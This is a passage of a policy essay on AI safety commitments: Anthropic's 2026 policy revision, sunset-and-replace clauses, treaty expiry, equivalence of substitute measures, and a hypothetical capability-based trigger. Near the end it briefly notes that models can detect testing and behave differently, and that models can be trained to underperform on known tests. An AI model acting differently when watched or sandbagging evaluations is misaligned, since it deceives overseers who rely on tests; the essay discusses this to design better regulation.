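An honest developer and a cynical one could have published the same explanation, so outsiders have to look at other evidence, such as timing. Karnofsky began arguing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, which suggests that he wasn't reacting to a particular model. But on 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, and added that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold. Perhaps it had proved impossible to measure, or complying with it was about to become burdensome, or both.

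The direction of the changes is also informative, because a company that is learning should sometimes discover that a rule was too weak. Anthropic tightened its reporting and oversight, and in 2024 and 2025 it added thresholds that might have forced it to pause. But version 3.0 removed the promise to pause before any threshold had triggered a pause, and the stricter rules that remain mostly require the company to publish or explain something.

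The evidence also varies in quality. Outsiders can test Anthropic's filters by attacking them, and RAND has no obvious stake in whether Anthropic pauses. Karnofsky's claim that work on model weights displaced better security work is much harder to check, because he gives no figures for what the company neglected.

RAND's finding is also not enough to justify going ahead without meeting the security standard. If nobody can protect a dangerous model from theft, one possible conclusion is that nobody should train it yet. To reject that conclusion, Anthropic needs the further claim that the world would be less safe if it stopped while others continued. Two years of running the policy could teach Anthropic little about whether that claim is true, because it is about Anthropic's rivals.

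How Anthropic acts when safety requires sacrifices may be the best evidence of its commitment. In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had forced the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay could last longer if the work isn't satisfactory by January, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security.

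The six-week delay counts against the view that the company dropped its promise because it would never slow down. Mowshowitz had pledged in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is debatable whether six weeks qualifies, since the old policy might have required a stop of years and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the news. The delay was also the leadership's choice, and later leaders could choose differently. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he gives no threshold for judging when that point has come.

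Some features of the revision would be useful in an international agreement. The stricter safeguards remain as recommendations, so readers can see how far Anthropic's plans fall short of what it thinks the industry needs, and the company has to discuss the difference in its Risk Reports. An agreement could likewise require a country that weakened its pledge to keep the old standard on record and report its performance against it. Anthropic also publishes past versions and lists what changed, so critics don't have to find the changes themselves.

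Public goals also help if they are specific. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find as many ways past its weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this work in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic itself chose the goal, designed the comparison and announced the result.

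The revision most obviously lacked an independent party who could reject it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. Under a justified-retrogression procedure, Anthropic would have had to persuade people who gained nothing from approving the revision.

### One company's policy as evidence about states

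Much of this history comes from people who wrote the policy or worked under it. Karnofsky is candid about failures, including his own, but he is defending a change he had promoted for a year. Williams and Freund are outsiders who had to rely mainly on what Anthropic published. Nobody has compared Anthropic with a similar company that kept its promise, which would settle the matter.

Unlike a company, a government can impose the same safeguard on every developer in its territory, which removes part of the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for loosening its commitments. It can also demand evidence that a company would rather not produce. Under a treaty, other parties could object when a state weakened its pledge, or weaken their own in response, whereas Anthropic's critics could only complain. But rival states can also cite careless competitors as a reason to loosen their commitments,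 and that reason is probably stronger for them, because a government that fears losing a military race has more at stake than market share.

Thomas sees an advantage in having tried the policy voluntarily first. Companies learned that precise if-then promises are hard to write years in advance, and they learned this before any legislature had fixed such promises in law. A country could similarly label part of its pledge as a trial. Anthropic now does this by describing its new 14-day wait as experimental. The wait falls between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable models.

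Karnofsky also describes something close to the ratchet effect. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had thought that any later loosening would count as dishonourable. He was speaking with hindsight and about a company, but he helped to design these commitments.

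## Expiry dates, scheduled reviews and replacement rules

Critics could call Anthropic's 2026 revision a broken promise partly because the 2023 policy had no end date. If the company had promised to follow the policy for three years and then publish a successor, replacing it on time would have kept the promise. An end date lets a party change a commitment without breaking it, which should also make the party more willing to start with an ambitious one. But the date may arrive before anyone has agreed on a successor, so drafters have to decide in advance what will apply then.

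Lawmakers have four main options for ending or reviewing a rule. The rule can lapse on its end date, with no procedure for renewing it. It can end unless lawmakers re-enact it, usually after an evaluation. It can continue indefinitely while officials review it on a schedule, as they do with American appliance standards. Or, under a sunset-and-replace clause, it can be due to end on a set date or after a set event but stay in force until a replacement takes effect.

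| Design | If negotiators fail to agree | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | No rule is left | Anyone who wants a weaker rule or none |
| Re-enactment | No rule is left, sometimes after a grace period | Anyone who wants a weaker rule or none |
| Review only | The old rule continues | Anyone content with the old rule |
| Sunset and replace | The old rule continues until a successor is in force | Anyone content with the old rule, unless the clause includes a fallback |

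The last two designs give the same result when talks fail. A sunset-and-replace clause creates a duty to find a replacement, but a government that likes the old rule can neglect that duty as easily as it can neglect a review. The clause also needs a way to make delay unattractive.

### Treaties with end dates

Treaties often have end dates. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, concluded between 1925 and 2004, most of which had a limited duration. The share was just over half for environmental agreements and over 80 percent for economic ones, according to Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law*. A treaty with no stated duration continues indefinitely by default, so these end dates were deliberate choices.

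The 1962 coffee agreement shows how a limited term can help persuade states to sign. It set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted the shares to change. Because the agreement would expire, both groups could accept the first set of quotas. The United States joined for Cold War reasons and would probably have refused a permanent cartel. Later agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the first agreement to 30.8 percent under the last.

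Koremenos counts the end of the coffee cartel as a success because the problem the cartel addressed had gone away. Coffee growers may disagree, because prices fell sharply after the quotas collapsed in 1989. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same argument over whether a rule had ended because the danger had passed or because the parties had lost interest.

Koremenos also warns against treating a permanent treaty as a more serious commitment than a temporary one. States may accept a permanent treaty because it is so vague that it hardly requires them to change anything. This supports end dates for AI pledges, but the sample mostly records how states designed their agreements. Koremenos reports that many temporary agreements led to another one, but does not give the proportion that ended without a successor, which would be the most useful figure for an AI negotiator.

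### Sunset laws in American states

In 1976 Colorado passed the first state sunset law, under which a state agency closes on a set date unless the legislature re-creates it. By 1982, 36 states had some version, according to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002). Supporters hoped the threat of closure would make legislators evaluate agencies they would otherwise ignore.

*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) surveyed officials in the 35 states that then had sunset laws. Those states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies since 1976. Legislatures had closed almost one in five, modified one in three, and re-created slightly fewer than half with little or no change. These figures don't look like routine renewal, although Stephens wrote the report for Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted sunset laws. The closures are also less impressive than they seem, because some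 of the agencies were already inactive. Of the 16 that Mississippi scheduled for review in 1980, only one was still functioning.

A state's workload strongly affected how thoroughly it evaluated its agencies. A typical review took about 500 hours of staff time. Tennessee set aside 6,000 hours for its department of mental health and fewer than 50 for four agricultural boards. Alabama's law required votes on about 100 named agencies and every other "unit of government". In 1977 its House of Representatives voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, and it repeated the exercise the following year.

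Even the careful states had trouble judging the agencies they reviewed. Almost half told Stephens they lacked adequate measures of an agency's performance or value. A third heard only from the licensed professions the agencies regulated. When legislators rejected the evaluators' advice, the main reason was pressure from professional associations. AI developers would have the same advantage in a review of AI rules, since few other people would know or care enough to attend.

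Texas has one of the longest records of sunset reviews. It has completed 603 since 1977, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. It has abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, equal to about 7 percent of the number of reviews, and transferred or merged the work of another 54. The reviews have mostly led to amendments, and legislators have enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations since 2001.

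The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) explains that if legislators fail to pass a bill renewing an agency, the agency is abolished but may continue its business for up to a year. The threat of abolition makes renewal bills attractive to lobbyists. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, complains that special interests have used these "must pass" bills to expand what agencies do. Texas has exempted some bodies from abolition. Nine of the 12 entities the Commission reviewed in 2024–25 were not subject to it, according to its *Compliance Report* (2025).

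The threat of expiry may also wear off. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt of about 60 years of state data. They found that output per person rose by about 27 percent within ten years after a state adopted a sunset law. That is hard to believe for a law about reviewing agencies, and the effect shrank when they excluded states without a good comparison. Their explanation of why the gains faded after about five years is more convincing. They suggest that early reviews removed the weakest agencies, and the managers of the others then learned how to pass them.

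Some states gave up on automatic expiry. By 2014 five had repealed their sunset laws, according to the Mercatus Center. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* records one state that kept reviewing agencies but ended automatic closure in 1992. An agency there now stays open unless the legislature passes a bill to close it, so its supporters no longer have to get it renewed.

### New START ends without a successor

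New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It had a ten-year term, which the parties extended by five years in 2021, as the Kyiv Independent reported. Its terms allowed no further extension.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main numerical limits for another year, though without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. He later called New START a "badly negotiated deal" that was being "grossly violated". The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Washington wanted a new treaty instead, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

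Along with the caps, the two countries lost arrangements for sharing information and a commission where they could raise concerns, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, so the inspections had stopped well before the treaty expired. But if similar duties to share information in an AI agreement expired along with its limits, negotiators would lose the information they needed to write better limits.

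The United States could leave New START by letting it expire, without formally withdrawing or explaining why. Under a sunset-and-replace clause, the treaty would have stayed in force, and Washington would have had to give three months' notice to leave. That might have kept an undecided government in the treaty, though it wouldn't have stopped a determined one, and Trump's first reaction to the Russian offer sounds undecided. The clause would also have kept the United States under limits that did not cover China's growing arsenal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the United States and Russia will keep discussing a follow-on agreement, but no legal limits are in force while they talk.

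### Section 702 and the price of a grace period

Congress often gives laws an end date. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes an "overwhelming portion" of its legislation as temporary. One example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, which let American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. When Section 702 ends, the agencies generally have to return to an older law that requires individual orders. Its expiry therefore makes surveillance harder, whereas the expiry of a safety rule would loosen the limits on the people it regulates.

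In April 2026, Republican leaders failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal of Section 702, and Congress extended it only until 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026). On that day, Congress extended it again, with the House voting 261–111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). That extension ran out on 12 June, and Section 702 lapsed for the first time.

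Accounts of the failure differ. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) reports that talks broke down over President Trump's choice of a housing official to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. In EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), privacy campaigners blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. Neither account attributes the lapse to an evaluation that found the law didn't work.

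When Congress renewed Section 702, a US surveillance law, in 2024, it made 56 changes. Two years later, supporters and critics could not agree on what the resulting numbers showed, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*. An expiry date can force a vote, but legislators still need to decide beforehand what evidence to collect.

The lapse did not stop the surveillance. A court had reportedly approved it for another year in March, and a transition clause keeps existing orders in effect until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The grace period prevented a sudden gap, but it also let legislators miss the June deadline without much immediate effect.

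By November, the two sides were fighting over when to renew the law. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and privacy reforms looked more likely once the new members took their seats. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that a Republican senator planned to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before then. Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the programme, also wanted to act quickly, warning that a renewal early in 2027 would produce "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, who wants stronger privacy protections, said he had never felt so close to real reform. Congress had not renewed the law as of 20 November.

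A party that expects to be stronger after the deadline therefore has a reason to stall, whatever it thinks of the evidence. In AI, that could be a country that expects its developers to take the lead within a year.

### Food-safety measures that have to earn their keep

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health normally requires countries to base their protective measures on a risk assessment. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a country to adopt a provisional measure based on the relevant information available. The country must also seek the evidence needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

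The WTO's Appellate Body applied these duties in a 1999 ruling on Japan's rules for fruit imports. To keep out an insect called the codling moth, Japan required exporters to prove that their pest treatment worked on each variety of a fruit separately, even if it had already worked on other varieties. The United States objected, and the Appellate Body found that Japan had neither looked for the right evidence nor reviewed the rule in a reasonable time. The time allowed depends partly on how hard the evidence is to obtain. Japan had taken about four years, and it could have found out fairly easily whether varieties differed.

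In a 2003 case about apples, the Appellate Body held that a country may use the exception only if the evidence is too limited for an adequate risk assessment, and that scientific uncertainty alone is not enough. In a 2008 dispute about beef from hormone-treated cattle, it accepted that new research can make previously sufficient evidence insufficient. AI regulators would need that flexibility, because a new kind of model can make years of test results much less informative.

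If a country neglects its review, the measure doesn't lapse. To end it, another country has to bring a case and win, which can take years. In December 2019 the Appellate Body also lost the members it needed to hear appeals. Exporters have a reason to challenge only measures that are too strict, so an AI agreement could copy the duty to look for evidence but would need someone else to start a review when a provisional rule was too weak.

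### Ozone limits that continue and exemptions that expire

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a better default, which is to review its rules regularly. At least every four years, its parties must assess the treaty's controls using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. They can then adjust the limits and timetables for chemicals the treaty already covers.

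The parties first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The adjustment binds every party, normally six months after formal notice, without each country having to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. If the parties can't agree on either, the existing limits continue.

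The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the developed countries' deadline forward to 1996.

Some uses, notably asthma inhalers, had no good substitute in time. A country can ask for an essential-use exemption if the use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible. The country must also have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and any emissions, and existing stocks must be inadequate. An expert panel reviews the request, and the parties decide how much of the chemical to allow and for which years. The exemptions shrank as companies brought out CFC-free inhalers, and ended in the mid-2010s.

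If the parties fail to agree on an exemption, the ban applies, so a country that wants one has to keep persuading the others. Some exemptions were still large. For 2005, the United States obtained "critical-use" exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide equal to more than a third of its 1991 use. The parties had to hold a special meeting in 2004 to settle the matter.

The treaty also had a side effect its drafters had not provided for. Many companies replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed to an amendment that phases HFCs down. They fixed the mistake by adding a control and did not have to bring CFCs back.

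That limits what we can learn from the Montreal Protocol about mistaken AI rules. As the evidence against CFCs grew and substitutes became available, the parties had good reasons to tighten the main limits. They never had to find out whether the same procedure could remove a major limit that had turned out to be useless.

### A clause for the invented country

A sunset-and-replace clause for the invented country could combine the Montreal Protocol's default with Article 5.7's duty to look for evidence. Suppose the country's pledge, with its threshold of 10^26 operations and its biology tests, takes effect on 1 January 2028. Developers also send officials a short confidential notice of every run above 10^24 operations, so officials can see what the main threshold misses.

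1. **Scheduled start.** The search for a successor begins on 1 January 2030 unless something triggers it earlier.
2. **Early triggers.** It begins at once if a technical panel finds a dangerous ability in a model trained below the threshold, or if forty new models in a row answer nearly all the biology questions correctly.
3. **Replacement period.** The country has six months to propose a successor. The panel has three months to judge it, which leaves three for developers to prepare.
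4. **End date.** The old pledge ends a year after the search began, provided that an approved successor is in force.
5. **Default.** If there is no successor by then, a fallback written by the panel applies until there is one.

The panel approves a successor if it gives at least the same protection, or if the country has justified weaker protection under the justified-retrogression procedure. The panel publishes the fallback at the start of the replacement period, so everyone knows what will apply if no successor is approved. The parties can reject the fallback only by a two-thirds majority. If they do, the old pledge continues for another year while the panel writes a new fallback.

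Suppose that in March 2029 the panel finds that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations can help a novice with a biological weapon. Such a model would appear at roughly that time if the computation needed for a dangerous model halves every year, as assumed earlier. The replacement period starts immediately, and the old pledge is due to end in March 2030, almost three years before an ordinary five-year review round would have ended. Until then, the country can lower its threshold at any time.

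For this pledge, the fallback might lower the reporting threshold to 10^25 and require the trial with non-experts for models that pass the biology questions. But a fallback shouldn't tighten every rule automatically. If the panel has found a test useless for every model, the fallback should drop it, and if the problem is that a rule is too burdensome, tightening it would make the problem worse. The reporting duties should continue under any fallback, as they would under the justified-retrogression procedure.

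Triggers have weaknesses too. Developers can train their models to pass the biology questions, so the panel should be able to try new questions before the second trigger takes effect. The clause also needs a limit on how often triggers can restart the process, so that reviewers don't have too many decisions to make at once, as Alabama's legislators did.

### Who gains from delay

If a rule lapses when talks on replacing it fail, a government that wants weaker rules can refuse every proposal and wait. If the rule stays in force, a government content with a bad rule can do the same. Its country might be home to a company that sells the tests the rule requires, or to a large developer that can easily afford them when smaller foreign rivals can't.

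The second problem has arisen in New York, where state law since 1982 has generally required public employers to keep observing an expired union contract until they and the union agree on a new one. Employers complain that this gives unions little reason to accept a less generous contract. Unions reply that without the law, employers could gain by waiting for the contract to expire.

The earlier two-period example can help drafters choose between these dangers. In that example, a good rule brings a benefit of 10 and a bad one does harm of 6, so a rule should stay in force after talks fail if the chance that it is still right, given everything learned so far, is above 37.5 percent. If losing a good rule would also cause lasting damage of 30, the threshold drops to about 13 percent. If the lasting damage would instead come from keeping a bad rule, and would be 12, the threshold rises to about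 64 percent.

Keeping a rule in force is therefore usually the better default if the rule was worth adopting and no evidence against it has emerged since. But this calculation assumes that the talks fail, and the choice of default also affects how hard the parties try to agree.

The panel's fallback gives governments less reason to stall, because neither a government that wants no rule nor one that likes the old rule can count on getting its way. But a government that expects to like the fallback can still gain by blocking a successor rule, and all the parties will try to influence the panel while it writes the fallback.

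Drafters could reduce this problem by borrowing a method from American baseball, where an arbitration panel settles some salary disputes by choosing either the player's figure or the club's, and can't choose a figure in between. If the AI panel had to choose one side's proposal as the fallback, each side would have a reason to be moderate, since an extreme proposal would probably lose. But the panel would also need the power to reject both proposals, because two governments racing each other might each propose a rule that protects nobody.

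Governments may not want to give a panel this much power, and a government that dislikes the panel's decision can still leave the agreement. The clause would help most when governments are undecided or distracted, or find it convenient to let a deadline pass.

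## Replacing a measure with an equivalent one

Under a sunset-and-replace clause, the invented country has to wait for a date or a trigger before it can change its pledge. If the no-backsliding rule covers the level of protection, the country can replace a measure at any time with one that protects people at least as well. This is equivalent-measure substitution, and it lets a government keep its safety promise while it learns which methods work.

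Someone has to establish that two measures give the same protection. Governments have done this for decades with imported food, ship exhaust and industrial flares. A different party makes the decision in each field, and who decides has affected the results at least as much as the wording of the test.

### Food: the importer can refuse

Under Article 4 of the WTO food-safety agreement, an importing country must accept a foreign measure that differs from its own if the exporter "objectively demonstrates" that the measure achieves the importer's chosen level of protection. An importer might require a chemical wash for chicken, while the exporter controls infection on the farm. The exporter must supply the scientific evidence, and the importer judges it.

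During the negotiations, one delegation described recognition of equivalence as a right of exporting countries. In practice, importing countries have gained a right to refuse it, according to Delev and Greaves Siew (2024) in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*. They count only 36 decisions recognising equivalence since 1995, although nearly a tenth of the trade concerns governments raise in the responsible WTO committee involve equivalence.

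Evidence is expensive to produce, especially for poorer countries, and regulators disagree about which measurements matter. An importing country may also refuse recognition to protect its own farmers, or because other countries could then ask for the same treatment. Recognition has worked better between Australia and New Zealand, whose regulators consult regularly and had already aligned many of their standards. Delev and Greaves Siew conclude that regulators must trust each other first, and suggest building that trust through joint inspections. Countries racing to build AI would start with very little trust in each other's regulators.

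Lawyers also disagree about what the exporter has to match. In a dispute over salmon imports into Australia, the WTO's Appellate Body distinguished the level of protection a country chooses from the measures it uses to reach that level. On one reading, an importer whose own measures fall short of its chosen level could reject a foreign measure that works just as well as its own. Delev and Greaves Siew think the exporter should only have to match what the importer's measures actually achieve. Litigation has not settled much, and Regan (2012) complained that the first WTO case about an equivalence regime, which concerned Chinese poultry, left the novel questions undiscussed.

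### Ships: the flag state can say yes

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, leaves the decision to a ship's flag state, the country where the owner has registered it. That government has an incentive to be lenient, because shipowners can choose where to register and a strict flag state risks losing business. Under *Regulation 4 Equivalents*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, the flag state may approve any equipment, fuel or method that is "at least as effective in terms of emissions reductions" as the one the treaty requires. It must tell the IMO, which informs the treaty's other parties, but it doesn't need their consent. The regulation assigns no burden of proof.

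The best-known equivalent is the exhaust scrubber. Since 2020 the IMO has limited the sulphur in marine fuel to 0.5 percent in most of the ocean, and heavy fuel oil usually contains 2 to 3 percent. A ship can switch to cleaner, more expensive fuel, or keep burning heavy fuel oil and spray seawater through the exhaust to remove the sulphur. Researchers on a cargo ship found that its scrubber cut sulphur dioxide by 97 percent, according to MIT News' *Burning heavy fuel oil with scrubbers is the best available option*. More than 5,800 ships now have scrubbers, up from fewer than 1,000 in 2018.

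The substitution succeeded when judged by emissions to the air. But most scrubbers pump their used water into the sea, and this water is acidic and contains heavy metals and toxic organic compounds. Ships discharge more than 200 million cubic metres of it into the Baltic each year, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Millions in costs due to discharge of scrubber water*. In *Strong economic incentives of ship scrubbers promoting pollution*, Lunde Hermansson, Hassellöv and colleagues (2024) estimated the damage to the Baltic at more than €680 million between 2014 and 2022. They also calculated that ships with scrubbers had made a surplus of €4.7 billion by the end of 2022. One can't simply subtract the damage from the surplus, because the surplus is worldwide and the damage figure rests on models of what people would pay to avoid harm to the sea.

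The study that MIT News describes reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It counted everything from refining the fuel to burning it, and found that heavy fuel oil with a scrubber did the least harm on nearly all of the ten environmental measures it used. Most chemicals in the water were at least ten times below strict American and European limits for industrial waste. The shipping company Oldendorff Carriers paid for part of the research, and one of its managers was a co-author. Both studies could be right, because the MIT result is for the open ocean, where a moving ship dilutes the discharge thousands of times, while the Baltic is a busy and nearly enclosed sea.

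Under Regulation 4, flag states must "endeavour" not to damage the environment, but the test of equivalence counts only emissions reductions. Coastal states have therefore been restricting scrubber discharges themselves. *Verdrag inzake de bescherming van het mariene milieu* (2026), published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, reproduces a 2025 decision by the OSPAR Commission, through which governments protect the north-east Atlantic. Its members are to ban discharges from the most common type of scrubber in ports and internal waters by July 2027, and from every type by July 2029. According to the decision, more than 40 countries already had local restrictions, and the IMO still hadn't agreed on global ones.

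The IMO has since moved its own deadline to 2027. IMO's *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session* records that its expert group needed at least one in-person meeting to finish its work and had no money for it until Britain pledged £40,000. Two environmental groups proposed a broader test that would judge scrubber discharges against a ship burning low-sulphur fuel. Some delegations saw merit in this, and others disputed the evidence behind it. The industry also wants a broader comparison but expects a different result. In Ship & Bunker's *Clean Shipping Alliance Questions Basis for Greenland Scrubber Discharge Ban* (2026), a group of shipping companies argues that regulators should compare "complete fuel pathways".

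Approving a substitute also gives those who invest in it a reason to defend it. Spain will ban discharges from every type of ship scrubber in July 2027, two years before it has to, and the ban will cover its Mediterranean ports. Schuler (2026) reports in *Spain to Ban Ship Scrubber Wastewater Discharges Starting July 2027* that Spanish shipowners object partly because they invested heavily in scrubbers under the existing rules. Lunde Hermansson and her colleagues answer that more than 95 percent of ships with the most common systems recover their costs within five years. A developer that had rebuilt its safety systems around an approved substitute would make the same objection as the shipowners, but AI changes too quickly for regulators to promise it five years to recover its costs.

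### Flares: a regulator decides

American air-pollution law is closer to what an AI agreement needs, because it lets plants substitute another method where regulators can't easily measure the result. A flare burns a plant's waste gas in the open air, so there is no chimney to sample from. The rules instead prescribe how the flare must operate. EPA's *Alternative Means of Emission Limitation for Flares* explains that under the Clean Air Act, a plant can ask to use an "alternative means of emission limitation", which must reduce emissions at least as much as the standard would.

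The applicant has to convince the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who decides after public notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A similar provision for the oil and gas industry (EPA, 2024) lets the agency attach operation and maintenance conditions to its approval.

Dow applied in August 2014 to use a new kind of flare at two plants in Texas, according to EPA's *Receipt of Approval Requests for the Operation of Pressure-Assisted Multi-Point Ground Flare* (2015). The agency published its approval almost 13 months later in its *Notice of Final Approval for the Operation of Pressure-Assisted Multi-Point Ground Flares* (2015). It then wrote a framework to speed up similar requests. Lyondell, another chemical company, later asked to use such flares, and the agency approved the request in September 2020, less than four months after public notice. EPA's *Notice of Final Approval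 for an Alternative Means of Emission Limitation* (2020) records no adverse comments. The approvals show that a regulator can settle such requests in a reasonable time, but not how well the flares performed afterwards.

Approving replacements one company at a time is still slow. For methane leaks, EPA uses a separate procedure to approve new detection methods against criteria it published in advance. EPA's *Oil and Natural Gas* lists some methods as valid for a single oil basin and others for the whole industry. An AI panel could likewise approve a new safety test once for every developer and specify which kinds of model it is valid for.

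### Alternatives under the EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets duties for developers of models with systemic risk, already gives them a way to substitute measures. Until an official European standard exists, a developer can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission assesses.

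The developer bears the burden of proof, as Dow or a food exporter does, but the test is looser because the alternative only has to be adequate to meet the duties in the Act, not equal to the code. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission nevertheless suggested that such developers compare their measures with the code's and explain the gaps.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published the same month, also allows for substitution by its signatories. Its safety chapter recognises that a developer may achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means, and that others should then consider adopting them. This passage is in the introductory part and sets up no procedure. The security provisions are more definite, and let a signatory replace many of the listed precautions with alternatives that achieve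 the same stated objectives.

The code also has a test of equivalence for whole models. A signatory can do less, for instance by skipping an outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has gone through the full process. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the signatory must not know of anything else about it that would raise the risk. The test uses benchmarks sensibly because it relies on low scores.

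There is little practice to learn from so far. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it had to demonstrate compliance in its own way. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models only since August 2026.

### A capability trigger for the invented country

The hypothetical country now wants to replace its threshold of 10^26 operations with a trigger based on what a model can do. Developers already send officials a short notice of every training run above 10^24 operations. Under the new pledge, they would also give each model from those runs a screening test of practical tasks. Any model that did well would be subject to the full reporting duties and the trial with non-experts.

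The panel should first list everything the old threshold does. It selects models for testing, but it also gives officials notice before training begins, because a developer knows its computing budget in advance. Testing can't provide that notice because it requires a model to exist, and by then someone may have stolen the model. If the panel compared only how well the two measures select models, it would repeat the mistake in the scrubber rule, which counted one effect and left out another. The country can solve this by keeping the advance notice and screening each model at intervals during training.

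Then the panel needs evidence about which models each measure selects. The full trial has to include some models that neither measure selected, or the panel will never find the dangerous ones that both miss. Suppose the panel runs the trial on 40 models and finds that 10 are dangerous. The threshold caught 6 of the 10, and the screening test caught all 10. If both were equally good at catching dangerous models, the chance that the test would be right about all four models on which they differ would be 1 in 16. The panel can therefore be fairly confident that the new trigger is no worse than the threshold is today.

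But the threshold has become less accurate since the country adopted it, when it may have caught 95 percent of dangerous models. Ten successes can't show that the new trigger is that good, because one that missed a quarter of all dangerous models would still catch ten out of ten about 6 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the trigger misses fewer than one in twenty, the panel would need to see it catch 59 dangerous models without a miss, and there may never be that many.

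The panel therefore has to choose a baseline, as the lawyers did in the salmon dispute. Requiring a new measure only to match what the existing one actually achieves may be fair to food exporters, but under a ratchet it would let a government wait until its threshold caught almost nothing and then replace it with something barely better. The original level is the safer baseline, but the country may never be able to prove that it has reached that level.

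The country can avoid much of this problem by adding the new trigger before it drops the old one. For a year or two, a model would face the full duties if it exceeded the threshold or did well on the screening test. A ratchet allows this addition because the two measures together can't catch fewer dangerous models than the threshold alone, even if the test is bad. If the test catches every dangerous model that the threshold catches during that time, the country has a good argument for dropping the threshold. Meanwhile, developers of large weather models have to keep filing reports, which seems tolerable.

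### When neither effect can be measured

The trial with non-experts is only a better proxy, though these calculations treat it as the truth. It can show that volunteers got further with a model's help, but not how many attacks the country's pledge prevented, which nobody can count under the old pledge either. With flares, the quantity that matters is physical, so engineers can measure it in a test even if they can't monitor it every day.

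Current evaluations are far from that, as Anthropic found when months of research couldn't settle how much biological risk its models posed. Models can often detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a known test, which is easier than hiding a huge training run from inspectors. A capability trigger therefore measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but is easier to cheat.

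Safeguards are easier to compare when they do the same job in the same way. If a developer wants to replace one filter for dangerous questions with another, the panel can pay the same attackers to spend the same number of hours on each. Even then, counting failures can mislead. Suppose the old filter fails against 4 attacks in 1,000 and the new one against 3. If one of those three attacks works for every dangerous question, the new filter is much worse.

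A filter and a policy of giving the model only to vetted laboratories can't be compared through such a contest. The panel would have to work out how an attacker might get past each safeguard, how many people could do it, and how soon anyone would notice. Competent experts could disagree about all three, so whether the safeguards are equivalent is a judgement. Treating it as a measurement in an agreement would mostly help whoever could afford the most impressive report.

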